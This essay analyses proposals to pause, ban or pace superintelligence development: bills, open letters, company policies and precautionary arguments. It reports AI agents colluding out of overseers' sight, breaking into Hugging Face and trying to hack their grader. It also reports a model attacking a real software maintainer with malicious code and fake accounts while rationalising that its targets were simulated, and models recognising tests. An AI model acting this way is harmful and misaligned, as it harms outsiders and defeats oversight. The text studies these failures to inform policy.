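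The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for powerful AI systems to be developed only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive and ...". This doesn't really require perfect foresight, since a manageable risk can be above zero, and a regulator who approves a drug is confident of roughly the same two things. The letter also asked labs to spend the six months on shared safety protocols that would make their systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a very demanding standard, but one that prosecutors do meet in criminal trials. The main problem is that the letter didn't specify who "we" were, and so whose confidence would end a government moratorium. It also gave the pause a minimum length but no maximum. One government could have lifted the moratorium after six months and another could have kept it for decades, and both would have been following the letter.

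No leading lab stopped. Amodei (2026), who runs one of the companies that the letter asked to stop, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. He compares studying their alignment then to learning human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". This is close to Goertzel's old argument that people have to build early systems before they can learn how to make later ones safe. Amodei now thinks the models are good enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

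The institute's much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it defines as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks.

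Scientists can reach a consensus on safety from evidence, without a mathematical proof, as they have for airliners. But the signatories didn't specify who would decide which scientists count or how many could dissent from a "broad" consensus. Developers could work toward a consensus by producing good evidence, but they have less control over public support. Voters might accept that a superintelligence would be safe and still oppose it because of their jobs, their religion or their dislike of the people building it. The prohibition could therefore remain in place even after every doubt about safety had been resolved. The signatories openly asked for a prohibition and made public consent a separate condition, so it would be wrong to call the statement a ban disguised as a safety test.

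### The break-in at Hugging Face

Both letters were mostly about future dangers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had supposedly isolated the agents from one another, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unapproved message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

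*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, adds that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, and quotes agents' messages such as "We should obey collective". Amodei writes that agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. He concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. METR's finding about the motive makes the episode look more like cheating on an exam, though on an alarming scale, than like a revolt.

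The agents broke in during a test, before any public release, so a law that required evidence only before release would not have prevented it. The incident complicates Goertzel's plan to build systems first and then study them, because the study itself caused the break-in. But it also cheaply produced better evidence about how groups of agents misbehave than anyone could have had in 2023.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

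On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI for a time.

Only a new act of Congress could lift the ban, whatever evidence of safety emerged. People who broke it could go to prison for up to 20 years. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from earlier that month, also proposes a "corporate death penalty" for companies and would have a new federal agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. This may be terrible policy, but it isn't a pretext for a halt, because the title openly calls it a ban.

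The scope of Sanders's proposed superintelligence ban is not entirely clear. The earlier summary defines a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill itself defines superintelligence as a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Even this narrower definition covers far more than AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly everything. If "human performance" means that of an ordinary person, a prosecutor could make a reasonable case that the ban covers models people already use.

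The pause would begin immediately and cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. Stan reports that it would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

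This exit condition shares a flaw with California's nuclear law, which is that the people under the halt can do nothing to end it. A company could make its models much safer without ending the pause any sooner. The pause would end when Congress had funded the department, the president had appointed people to run it, and those people had written rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, notes that President Trump has resisted recent calls for more oversight of AI, but a president who wanted the pause to end would have every reason to staff the department quickly and have it write lenient rules, while one who wanted it to continue could leave some jobs unfilled. Hardly any large agency fills every post, so "fully staffed" is a strange test to put in a law. The sponsors' earlier phrase, "up and running", would be easier to satisfy,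 and a deadline for Congress to vote on extending the pause would be better still.

The bill's other difficulty is its list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call reports that these include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions. Del Schlangen, writing in Reason in November 2026, counts six such traits and points out that the bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI and hack into computers, another ability on the list. Schlangen argues that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw AI that the leading labs have today. He adds that its criminal penalties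 cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

This seems to be the best objection to the bill. A temporary pause matters little for a model that the permanent part already forbids. Deception is the clearest example. A model that can write a convincing con artist for a novel has the ability to deceive people, and the bill forbids that ability however rarely the model uses it. Like the Delaney Clause, the list of forbidden capabilities could also grow stricter every year without a vote in Congress, as evaluators get better at finding hidden abilities in models. The sponsors want the new agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so in principle a developer could comply by removing them. But nobody has shown how to build a useful general-purpose model that is unable to deceive.

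Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and he spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs. By November he was talking about a "skinny bill" that he thought might attract Republicans. It would target only recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better AI systems. Schlangen replies that the full bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

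The sponsors base much of their case on broken promises. Sanders's office quotes Meta as saying it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology advanced beyond their safeguards. In 2023 Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of new models in the same situation. The office says none of them has taken meaningful steps to honor this. That was a little unfair to OpenAI, which had announced a two-week pause in some of its training on August 18, but the general argument is sound. A company that says it would stop at some level of danger has already accepted that halts can be justified, so the remaining dispute is over who decides. Casar told reporters that letting companies act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry." He said food trucks are regulated more than cutting-edge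 AI.

Some of the industry's employees agree. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI and thinks superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly. "We shouldn't be playing such games," he said in support of the bill. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI and also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican Congress.

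Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, is behind a similar bill in Britain. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) groups it with the American bill as an attempt to ban superintelligence outright.

Sanders had tried a less direct halt earlier in the year. On March 25 he introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate to stop the construction of new data centers, the buildings full of chips on which companies train and run AI. The moratorium would last until Congress passes legislation "that safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". Existing data centers could keep running, so companies could go on improving their models, but more slowly as they ran short of chips. Nobody has written the law that would end the moratorium. Congress might decide that a modest transparency act is enough, or it might argue for ten years over what a sufficient law would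 contain. AI developers could lobby for such a law, but they could not end the moratorium with any test result.

### Bills that set conditions on release

Other American bills would let AI development go ahead on conditions. A 2025 U.S. Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal would have barred anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without complying with a federal evaluation program, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. Developers had to take part in the program and hand over information, such as details of how they had trained the system, so they could comply even if the evaluation went badly. But the bill gave the Department of Energy 90 days to set up the program, and if the department was late, developers might have had no program to take part in and therefore no lawful way to deploy.

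By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three larger proposals, none of which had become law. Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in what a developer needs before it can act:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. A developer could release a model unless the government stepped in to block it.
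- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so a regulator that did nothing would leave the model on the shelf.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions do to others.

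The MONITOR Act comes closest to Akash's proposal that companies should carry the burden of proof. Such a rule could work like drug approval or like a ban, depending on what evidence the regulator accepts, how long it has to answer, and whether it must give reasons for refusing.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. Until then, companies would operate under the existing rules, and the public would bear the risk of the delay. The Sanders-Casar bill would instead make companies wait while officials write the rules. Eighteen months is far too long if Amodei is right that a swarm of agents could become catastrophic in 6 to 12 months, but if he is wrong, an immediate pause would sacrifice a great deal for little benefit. Oddly, both bills are written as if the speed of the bureaucracy were fixed, though a law could also have a small set of emergency rules take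 effect on the first day.

### Amodei's waiting periods

The most detailed proposal from inside the industry rejects both a pause and the idea of perfect safety. In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier". He explained that this doesn't mean halting training. It means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm it. He proposed three steps:

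1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its training process as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress. He says that some of this would be legally difficult without the government's help.
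3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anybody can verify compliance.

Amodei followed this at the end of November with an outline for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that we can never reduce risks "to precisely zero" but can make them very small with the right choices. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first and because the benefits are great. He believes people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

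Anthropic's CEO proposed five principles for AI legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing in general. 每经网's *Anthropic CEO提出AI立法五项原则，称已推迟下一代模型训练至少六周* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, describes the two provisions that could stop work. One is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for any model that could significantly improve the next generation. The other would let the government block the training or deployment of a model that doesn't meet safety requirements.

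A waiting period ends by itself unless an agency extends it, whether or not anybody has learned anything. A block on a model has no built-in end, so its length depends on the requirements for lifting it, which somebody still has to write. If Congress asked for a stated failure rate in realistic tests, a blocked developer would know what to do next. If it asked for confidence that the model was aligned, the developer of a general-purpose model might wait years for an official to feel confident, and Amodei's moderate proposal could halt development for as long as any bill from Sanders.

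In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as wanting any federal law to be mostly a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also wants companies to stay liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every regulation. Both proposals count against the suspicion that Anthropic wants a light federal rule to block tougher ones. Mowshowitz agrees with both, but he is much less convinced that good engineering and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He thinks Amodei has to believe this because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of staying at the frontier of AI development and pulling competitors toward better practices.

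Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for now, which Häggström finds pitifully short. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. If each waiting period delayed progress by its full length, gaining one year would take about four generations of models at 90 days each, six at 60 days, or 26 at 14 days. The real delay would be smaller, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. To gain a year or two, the waiting periods would have to get much longer, or most of the extra time would have to come from somewhere else.

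The company has also put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. 每经网 reports that the company wants to use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its files against theft, and that it has moved some technical staff to safety and monitoring. The delay is at least six weeks long, with a stated purpose and end date. Investors may not have expected it to be expensive. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, though share prices move for many reasons.

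*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. The group thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so the two countries would have to make a deal. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race to superintelligence, the group would want the United States to resume development, as slowly as it could without losing the race.

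Under this exit condition, the halt would end because a rival refused to join it, even though the group believes nobody would yet know how to make superintelligence safe. Ending the halt may well be the least bad choice in that situation. The condition also shows that not everyone who wants an immediate pause wants a permanent one, and that some who want a pause have thought harder about how it would end than the people who wrote the bills. The group disagrees with Amodei mostly about time. He thinks a year or two of work could make a great difference, but the group doesn't think that would be enough to align superintelligence with high confidence.

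### Halts that companies impose on themselves

Companies have also changed their own policies. In its 2023 scaling policy, Anthropic made a promise, quoted by Sanders's office, to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models. This was a safety condition in the full sense. Early in 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to halt regardless of what competitors did. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others go ahead, the least careful developers set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

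The argument has some merit, and governments make the same one when they refuse to disarm alone. But any company in a race could make it at any time, and a condition that a company can drop when it becomes inconvenient gives the public very little protection. A voluntary policy has the opposite weakness to the impossible standard Goertzel complained of, because the company can satisfy it by editing the document. Amodei instead offers to stop if Anthropic comes to believe that nobody can build AI safely, which depends entirely on what the company's leaders believe.

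OpenAI's 11-day pause is the clearest example of a temporary halt. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on September 20, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and ended the pause on October 1. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI has its strongest models continually test the barriers around them.

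OpenAI's halt resembles the grounding of the 737 MAX. A specific thing had gone wrong, so engineers could look for the cause and change it without having to show that the models were safe in general. A pause prompted by worry about superintelligence has no such fault to repair. OpenAI's halt was also easier to end because the company itself decided when it had done enough, and it had an incentive to decide quickly because every day of waiting cost it money. An outside regulator might have taken longer or found more problems.

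### Proof, bans and vague endings

None of these texts requires a mathematical proof of safety. The March version of SB 1047 came nearest, but it let developers proceed without making the determination that sounded like one. The Sanders-Casar ban, Sobel's bill and the *Statement on Superintelligence* openly call for a prohibition. Under some of the other texts, a halt could become lasting by accident because its end depends on someone other than the developer or on an undefined term. The data center bill has both problems. The Sanders-Casar pause has mainly the first, and the 2023 letter the second.

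| Text | What someone must show | Who judges | What can continue meanwhile | What ends the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | No hazardous capability, or else safeguards and no unreasonable risk | The developer first, then the attorney general and courts | Training and release with safeguards | Reducing the risk to a reasonable level |
| SB 1047, final version | Reasonable care | Auditors, and a court if harm is imminent or done | Training and release | No halt in advance |
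| 2023 pause letter | Confidence in positive effects and manageable risks | Unspecified | Work on systems no more powerful than GPT-4 | Unspecified, after at least six months |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | Scientific consensus and public support | Unspecified | Other AI | Both conditions |
| Sanders-Casar ban | Nothing would be enough | Not applicable | AI with none of the listed traits, subject to the pause | A new act of Congress |
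| Sanders-Casar pause | Nothing, until the department has rules | The new department | Systems below 10²⁵ operations | A fully staffed department with clear rules |
| Data center bill, 2026 | That Congress has passed a law protecting the public | Unspecified | Existing data centers | Passage of that law |
| MONITOR Act | Enough to win approval | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Work before release | Approval |
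| Amodei's waiting period | Nothing | An agency may extend it | Other uses of the model | 60 to 90 days |
| OpenAI's pause, 2026 | Better containment | OpenAI | Work on less capable models | OpenAI's decision, after 11 days |

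## Reasons to keep a standard that may never be met

Some people who want a very high safety standard accept that it could delay superintelligence for decades. They think halting unnecessarily would be a much smaller mistake than building a superintelligence that turns out to be dangerous.

### When nobody can correct the mistake

Engineers and regulators in other fields learned from failures that most people survived. The argument from irreversibility is that this won't work for superintelligence:

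1. People learn to prevent a kind of failure mainly by studying earlier cases of it.
2. If people lost control of a superintelligence, there might be nobody left to study the case, or nobody able to act on the lesson.
3. A halt leaves people free to build the system later, when they know more.

So the evidence has to come before the first attempt, and it has to be stronger than a bridge builder would need.

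The AI safety researcher Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that we all die because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. That is a judgment, not a measurement, but the argument works with far lower figures. Take the example ceiling of 0.1% per system from Clymer and colleagues, and suppose the catastrophe is one that nobody survives. If companies put 100 advanced systems into use each year, each exactly meets the ceiling, and the risks are independent, humanity's chance of getting through a year is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Over seven years it falls to about 50%. To keep the total risk over a century below 1%, a regulator would have to hold each of the 10,000 systems to about one in a million. (If the systems are near copies of each other, the total is lower, because surviving the first few is good evidence about the rest.)

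Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, compares superintelligence with the first atomic bomb in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. Before the Trinity test of 1945, some of the scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. By contrast, Browne says, today's leading AI scientists report that no technical means of controlling systems more intelligent than people is in sight.

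The Trinity scientists weren't certain either. A Los Alamos report from 1946 found a comfortable margin of safety but called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support. In 1954 a hydrogen bomb that American scientists expected to yield about 6 megatons yielded 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in its fuel. So a regulator who took Trinity as the model would ask AI developers for a careful calculation, not a proof. But the physicists could base their calculation on a good theory of how atomic nuclei behave, and nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligence would behave.

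Goertzel would answer that people can make their mistakes on weaker systems first. AI systems already fail in ways that everyone survives, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face, and researchers learn from these failures. One reply is that the most important failure may not appear in weaker systems. A system that couldn't win a fight with its operators has a good reason to cooperate whatever its goals are, so its cooperation is weak evidence about how a system that could win would behave. Nobody knows how much of what researchers learn from weak systems applies to strong ones, which makes it harder to choose between these views.

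The third premise is also open to doubt, since a halt can outlast its purpose, as Barnett feared. But unlike extinction, an overlong halt is a mistake that a later generation can correct.

### Who has to supply the evidence

Developers choose to create the risk, expect to profit from it, and hold the models and records needed to measure it. Other people would bear most of the loss, and nobody has asked whether they accept the risk. If there is too little evidence to settle whether a system is safe, the decision has to go against someone, and it seems fairer that it go against the developer.

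Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, builds a whole regulatory scheme on this idea. Miotti founded ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, and aimed the proposals at the governments attending Britain's AI safety summit of 2023. The scheme sorts AI systems by how much computing goes into training them:

- Above a "moratorium threshold", which would start at 10²⁴ operations, nobody could develop AI except a single international institution called MAGIC.
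- Between that and a lower "danger threshold", a company could go ahead only after giving a regulator affirmative evidence that the risk of extinction was acceptably low.
- Below the danger threshold, developers could carry on as before.

Miotti gives some examples of what companies might have to show: that they understand how a system reaches its conclusions, that they are aware of all the facts it has learned, and that breaking its safeguards would cost more than, say, $100,000. At a minimum, they would need compelling evidence that the system won't deceive people of its own accord. Miotti admits, however, that in practice AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety".

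If that is right, the scheme would close the middle band as well as the top one until somebody found out how to meet the requirement. Critics could call the middle band a hidden ban, but Miotti hides very little, since the admission appears right beside the requirement.

Yampolskiy adds a reason not to let developers judge their own systems. People whose careers, reputations and stock options depend on AI will find it very hard to accept that AI may be unsafe. He also thinks they reasonably fear that any first concession could lead to a moratorium or a ban. If he is right, developers may resist modest requests for evidence because they suspect the real aim is a ban.

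*Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), which ControlAI published in August, gives a more recent example. OpenAI had just announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking abilities, the most dangerous rating in its own framework, in one of its AIs. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for such assessments. OpenAI may have moved the work elsewhere, so this doesn't establish that it stopped checking, but it helps explain why outsiders don't want the company to be the only judge.

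One objection is that when developers lose by default, so do other people, such as patients whose diseases AI might have cured. Supporters can reply that everyone else still hasn't consented to the risk. In a 2023 poll that Miotti cites, 82% of Americans wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, though people who want a slower pace may not accept a halt.

The more serious objection is that the burden of proof doesn't determine how much proof to require. In American courts, a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, but the plaintiff in most civil suits only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. Someone could therefore agree that developers should supply the evidence and still want a modest standard. To justify a standard that may never be met, supporters need the argument from irreversibility as well as the argument from fairness.

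### A reason to look for a way

A company has little reason to pay for evidence of safety if it can sell its product without any, but it may put its best researchers on the problem if it can't sell until it has that evidence. This may be the most hopeful argument for a strict standard, though Miotti mentions it only in passing, writing that companies may have to "explore novel approaches" to satisfy a regulator.

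American limits on car exhaust are a good precedent. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90% within five or six years, though no car on the market came close. The companies said they couldn't do it in time. By the 1975 model year, most new American cars had catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust before it leaves the car. Regulators and Congress still had to postpone the original deadlines, but new cars met most of the targets by the early 1980s.

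Carmakers could keep selling cars under looser limits in the meantime, and those sales paid for the research. They also had a fair idea of the chemistry they needed. An AI company under a total halt would have no sales, and if it believed research could never meet the standard, it would do better to spend its money on lobbyists or move abroad. So the incentive to do the research is strongest when the halt is partial and the standard looks difficult but possible to meet.

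Dean Ball, the policy researcher who criticized SB 1047, raised a more basic difficulty about the *Statement on Superintelligence*. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he asked how anyone could prove that superintelligence is safe without first building it. He thought an official institution would have to build it, which would give control of it to governments that already have armies and police. "This sounds to me like the worst possible way to build superintelligence," he said. MAGIC is the kind of institution he had in mind.

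Supporters can answer that engineers learn a lot about an aircraft before its first flight, from theory, from its parts and from smaller models. But this answer is hard to reconcile with the argument from irreversibility. If nothing learned from weaker systems carries over to superintelligence, no company can do the research that the standard is supposed to encourage. If a good deal carries over, the case for Goertzel's plan to build and study weaker systems is stronger. Supporters can use both arguments only if they hold that we can learn something from weaker systems, but not enough to rely on without strong extra evidence. That position seems reasonable, though it is more modest than either argument alone.

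A company also has an incentive to produce whatever evidence the regulator accepts, even though that evidence may not show that its model is safe. For example, a careless regulator would accept a model that passes every test by recognizing when it is being tested.

### What the British tests found

During a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 targeted people who had no part in the exercise. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted but calls it a serious incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately switched on internet access and that the safeguards Anthropic uses for its general-release models were off. In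 nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside its assignment that affected real people and organizations.

During the attack, the model had described its targets as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether it would have stopped if it had known they were real. They replayed the situation in a simulation and added statements to the model's notes on its earlier work, saying that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

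The model often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated, and the clearly invalid ones always favored continuing. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning", probably to finish the task. They found similar but mostly milder problems in other companies' models. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, six of the eight models they tested sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs.

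Anthropic's newer models did so in at most 1% of runs. But they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had become better behaved or better at spotting tests.

The mismatch between the model's answers and its actions is the worst of these findings for a developer writing a safety case. Someone who had checked the model's values by asking it questions would have been reassured. Monitoring may also miss the problem, because a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may accept the excuse it finds there.

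These results are a reason to be less confident in current methods of training models to behave well. They don't rule out better methods, and they come only from hacking exercises, most of them simulated. A sealed test environment would have prevented the original incident, and the institute has since improved its own. The findings are therefore strong evidence against trusting a capable agent's good intentions, but much weaker evidence against using one that is securely confined.

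Some people inside the companies have drawn similar conclusions. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". It also quotes Ball, who now works at OpenAI, as saying a real loss of control is "entirely possible if we do not act". These statements carry some extra weight because they suggest that the speakers' own employer should slow down.

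### If nobody can meet the standard

Critics often assume that a standard no one has met is badly written. Supporters reply that if engineers can't find out whether a bridge will hold a train, the railway should keep the train off the bridge, and that it would be strange to relax the inspection because the bridge kept failing it.

Yampolskiy makes a similar appeal to prudence. He compares a gradual rise in AI's abilities to global warming of a few degrees over a century, and a sudden takeoff to warming of 100 degrees in a week. He writes that nobody knows which to expect, so people should be ready for the worst case. To those who say superintelligence is hundreds of years away, he answers that working out how to make it safe might take even longer. Being ready for the worst case doesn't necessarily mean stopping development, though, since it could also mean building stronger safeguards.

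Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, does treat missing evidence as a reason for a ban. Miotti argues that AI is gaining abilities much faster than researchers are learning to understand and control it, and cites Amodei's remark that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models. Miotti concludes that, since there is "no technical solution in sight" for controlling superintelligence, governments should prohibit it by treaty. In September, on the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Miotti urged governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026).

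The June article also argues that one brilliant scientist's solution wouldn't be enough, because another company or country could still rush ahead with an unsafe system. That is a good point about races, but it means the proposal is no longer a safety standard. Under *Taking control*, MAGIC could build powerful systems once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that they could do so safely. Miotti is openly asking for a ban, and the June article names no finding that would end it, so developers have no standard to meet.

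The bridge comparison is limited because inspectors can set the wrong requirement. If they demanded certainty, every bridge would fail, including the good ones, so a failure would be no reason to stop the trains. One way to check an AI safety standard is therefore to ask whether a safe system could pass it. Such a system could in principle come with strong evidence from its design, its inner workings and realistic tests. If a developer can't supply that kind of evidence for a system that might kill everyone, it is sensible to require the developer to stop until it can.

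### Sunstein's objection

These arguments all draw on the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require protective action before harm is certain. Under a weak version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments shouldn't put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage just because they lack full scientific certainty. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe.

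The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle forbids everything, including the precautions themselves. A country that bans the insecticide DDT to protect wildlife may get more malaria, so if it must avoid every activity that might do serious harm, it can neither allow DDT nor ban it. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give an answer only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. Applied to AI, the principle would forbid building superintelligence because of the risk of extinction, and forbid halting because people might die of diseases that AI could have cured.

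The usual reply is to restrict the principle to harms that are both catastrophic and irreversible, and Sunstein himself has defended narrower rules for such harms. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a careful version in 2006, borrowing from John Rawls. Gardiner would choose the option with the least bad worst case, but only when all of these conditions hold:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
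- People care relatively little about what they might gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that nobody could accept.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The last condition prevents people from stopping any project they choose by imagining a disaster. It also rules out the fallback argument Goertzel complained about, that it is better to be safe than sorry because the risk is above zero.

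Superintelligence fits the condition about probabilities well, since informed people disagree enormously about the odds. Most people would agree that extinction is unacceptable, and after 2026 it is hard to call it unrealistic that AI systems could escape their operators' control. The argument could fail on the condition about gains. Goertzel and Amodei both expect enormous benefits from advanced AI and care a great deal about getting them. Amodei also fears that an authoritarian state would get there first, which would give the cautious option a terrible worst case too. So the restricted principle supports a halt only if people can get much of the benefit without superintelligence and the halt also covers rivals.

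### Halting only part of AI

In Chapter 8 of the online essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) separates AI that governments should prohibit from AI they should manage. In Aguirre's view, the prohibition should mainly cover a runaway process that leads to superintelligence, with definitions as crisp as possible and rules that inspectors can check in practice. Managing the powerful general systems that already exist involves many gray areas and requires strong institutions. Elsewhere in the essay, Aguirre singles out systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. A program that only predicts protein shapes, however well, would be permitted.

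Aguirre would enforce the prohibition mostly through computer chips, which are much harder to copy and smuggle than software. Makers of AI chips could build in security features like those in modern phones. A chip could confirm its location, connect only to approved chips, or keep a model from running faster than a set speed. It could also perform a licensed amount of computing and then stop until it received new permission. A regulator could turn off a model by withholding that permission. This would give great power to whoever issues the licenses, which is similar to Ball's worry about MAGIC.

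Supporters say people would lose little if such a scheme works. UNSW BusinessThink's *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race* points out that AI already helps diagnose disease and speed up science, neither of which requires superintelligence. Johnnie Moore, who signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, wants powerful AI tools quickly but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*.

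It is getting harder to separate AI tools from autonomous, general-purpose systems. The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem ran on general-purpose models, and much of their value came from working for days with little human guidance. A rule against autonomy and generality would rule out some of the most useful AI. Under a rule based on computing power, MAGIC would have to keep adjusting the thresholds because, as Miotti concedes, better methods keep making systems more powerful for the same amount of computing. The proposed starting threshold of 10²⁴ operations is a tenth of the level in the Sanders-Casar pause. It may exempt most AI projects, but it would cover many of the models that people use every day.

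Aguirre's line is better because it leaves existing general systems in the managed category and prohibits only the step to superintelligence. Regulators would still have to recognize that step before a company took it.

Some supporters would accept a long slowdown instead of an open-ended halt. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan from the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. One of its authors, Thomas Larsen, wants the development of superintelligence to take "maybe a decade or so" rather than a single year. Another, Daniel Kokotajlo, says the delay would give people more time to prepare and to solve the problems.

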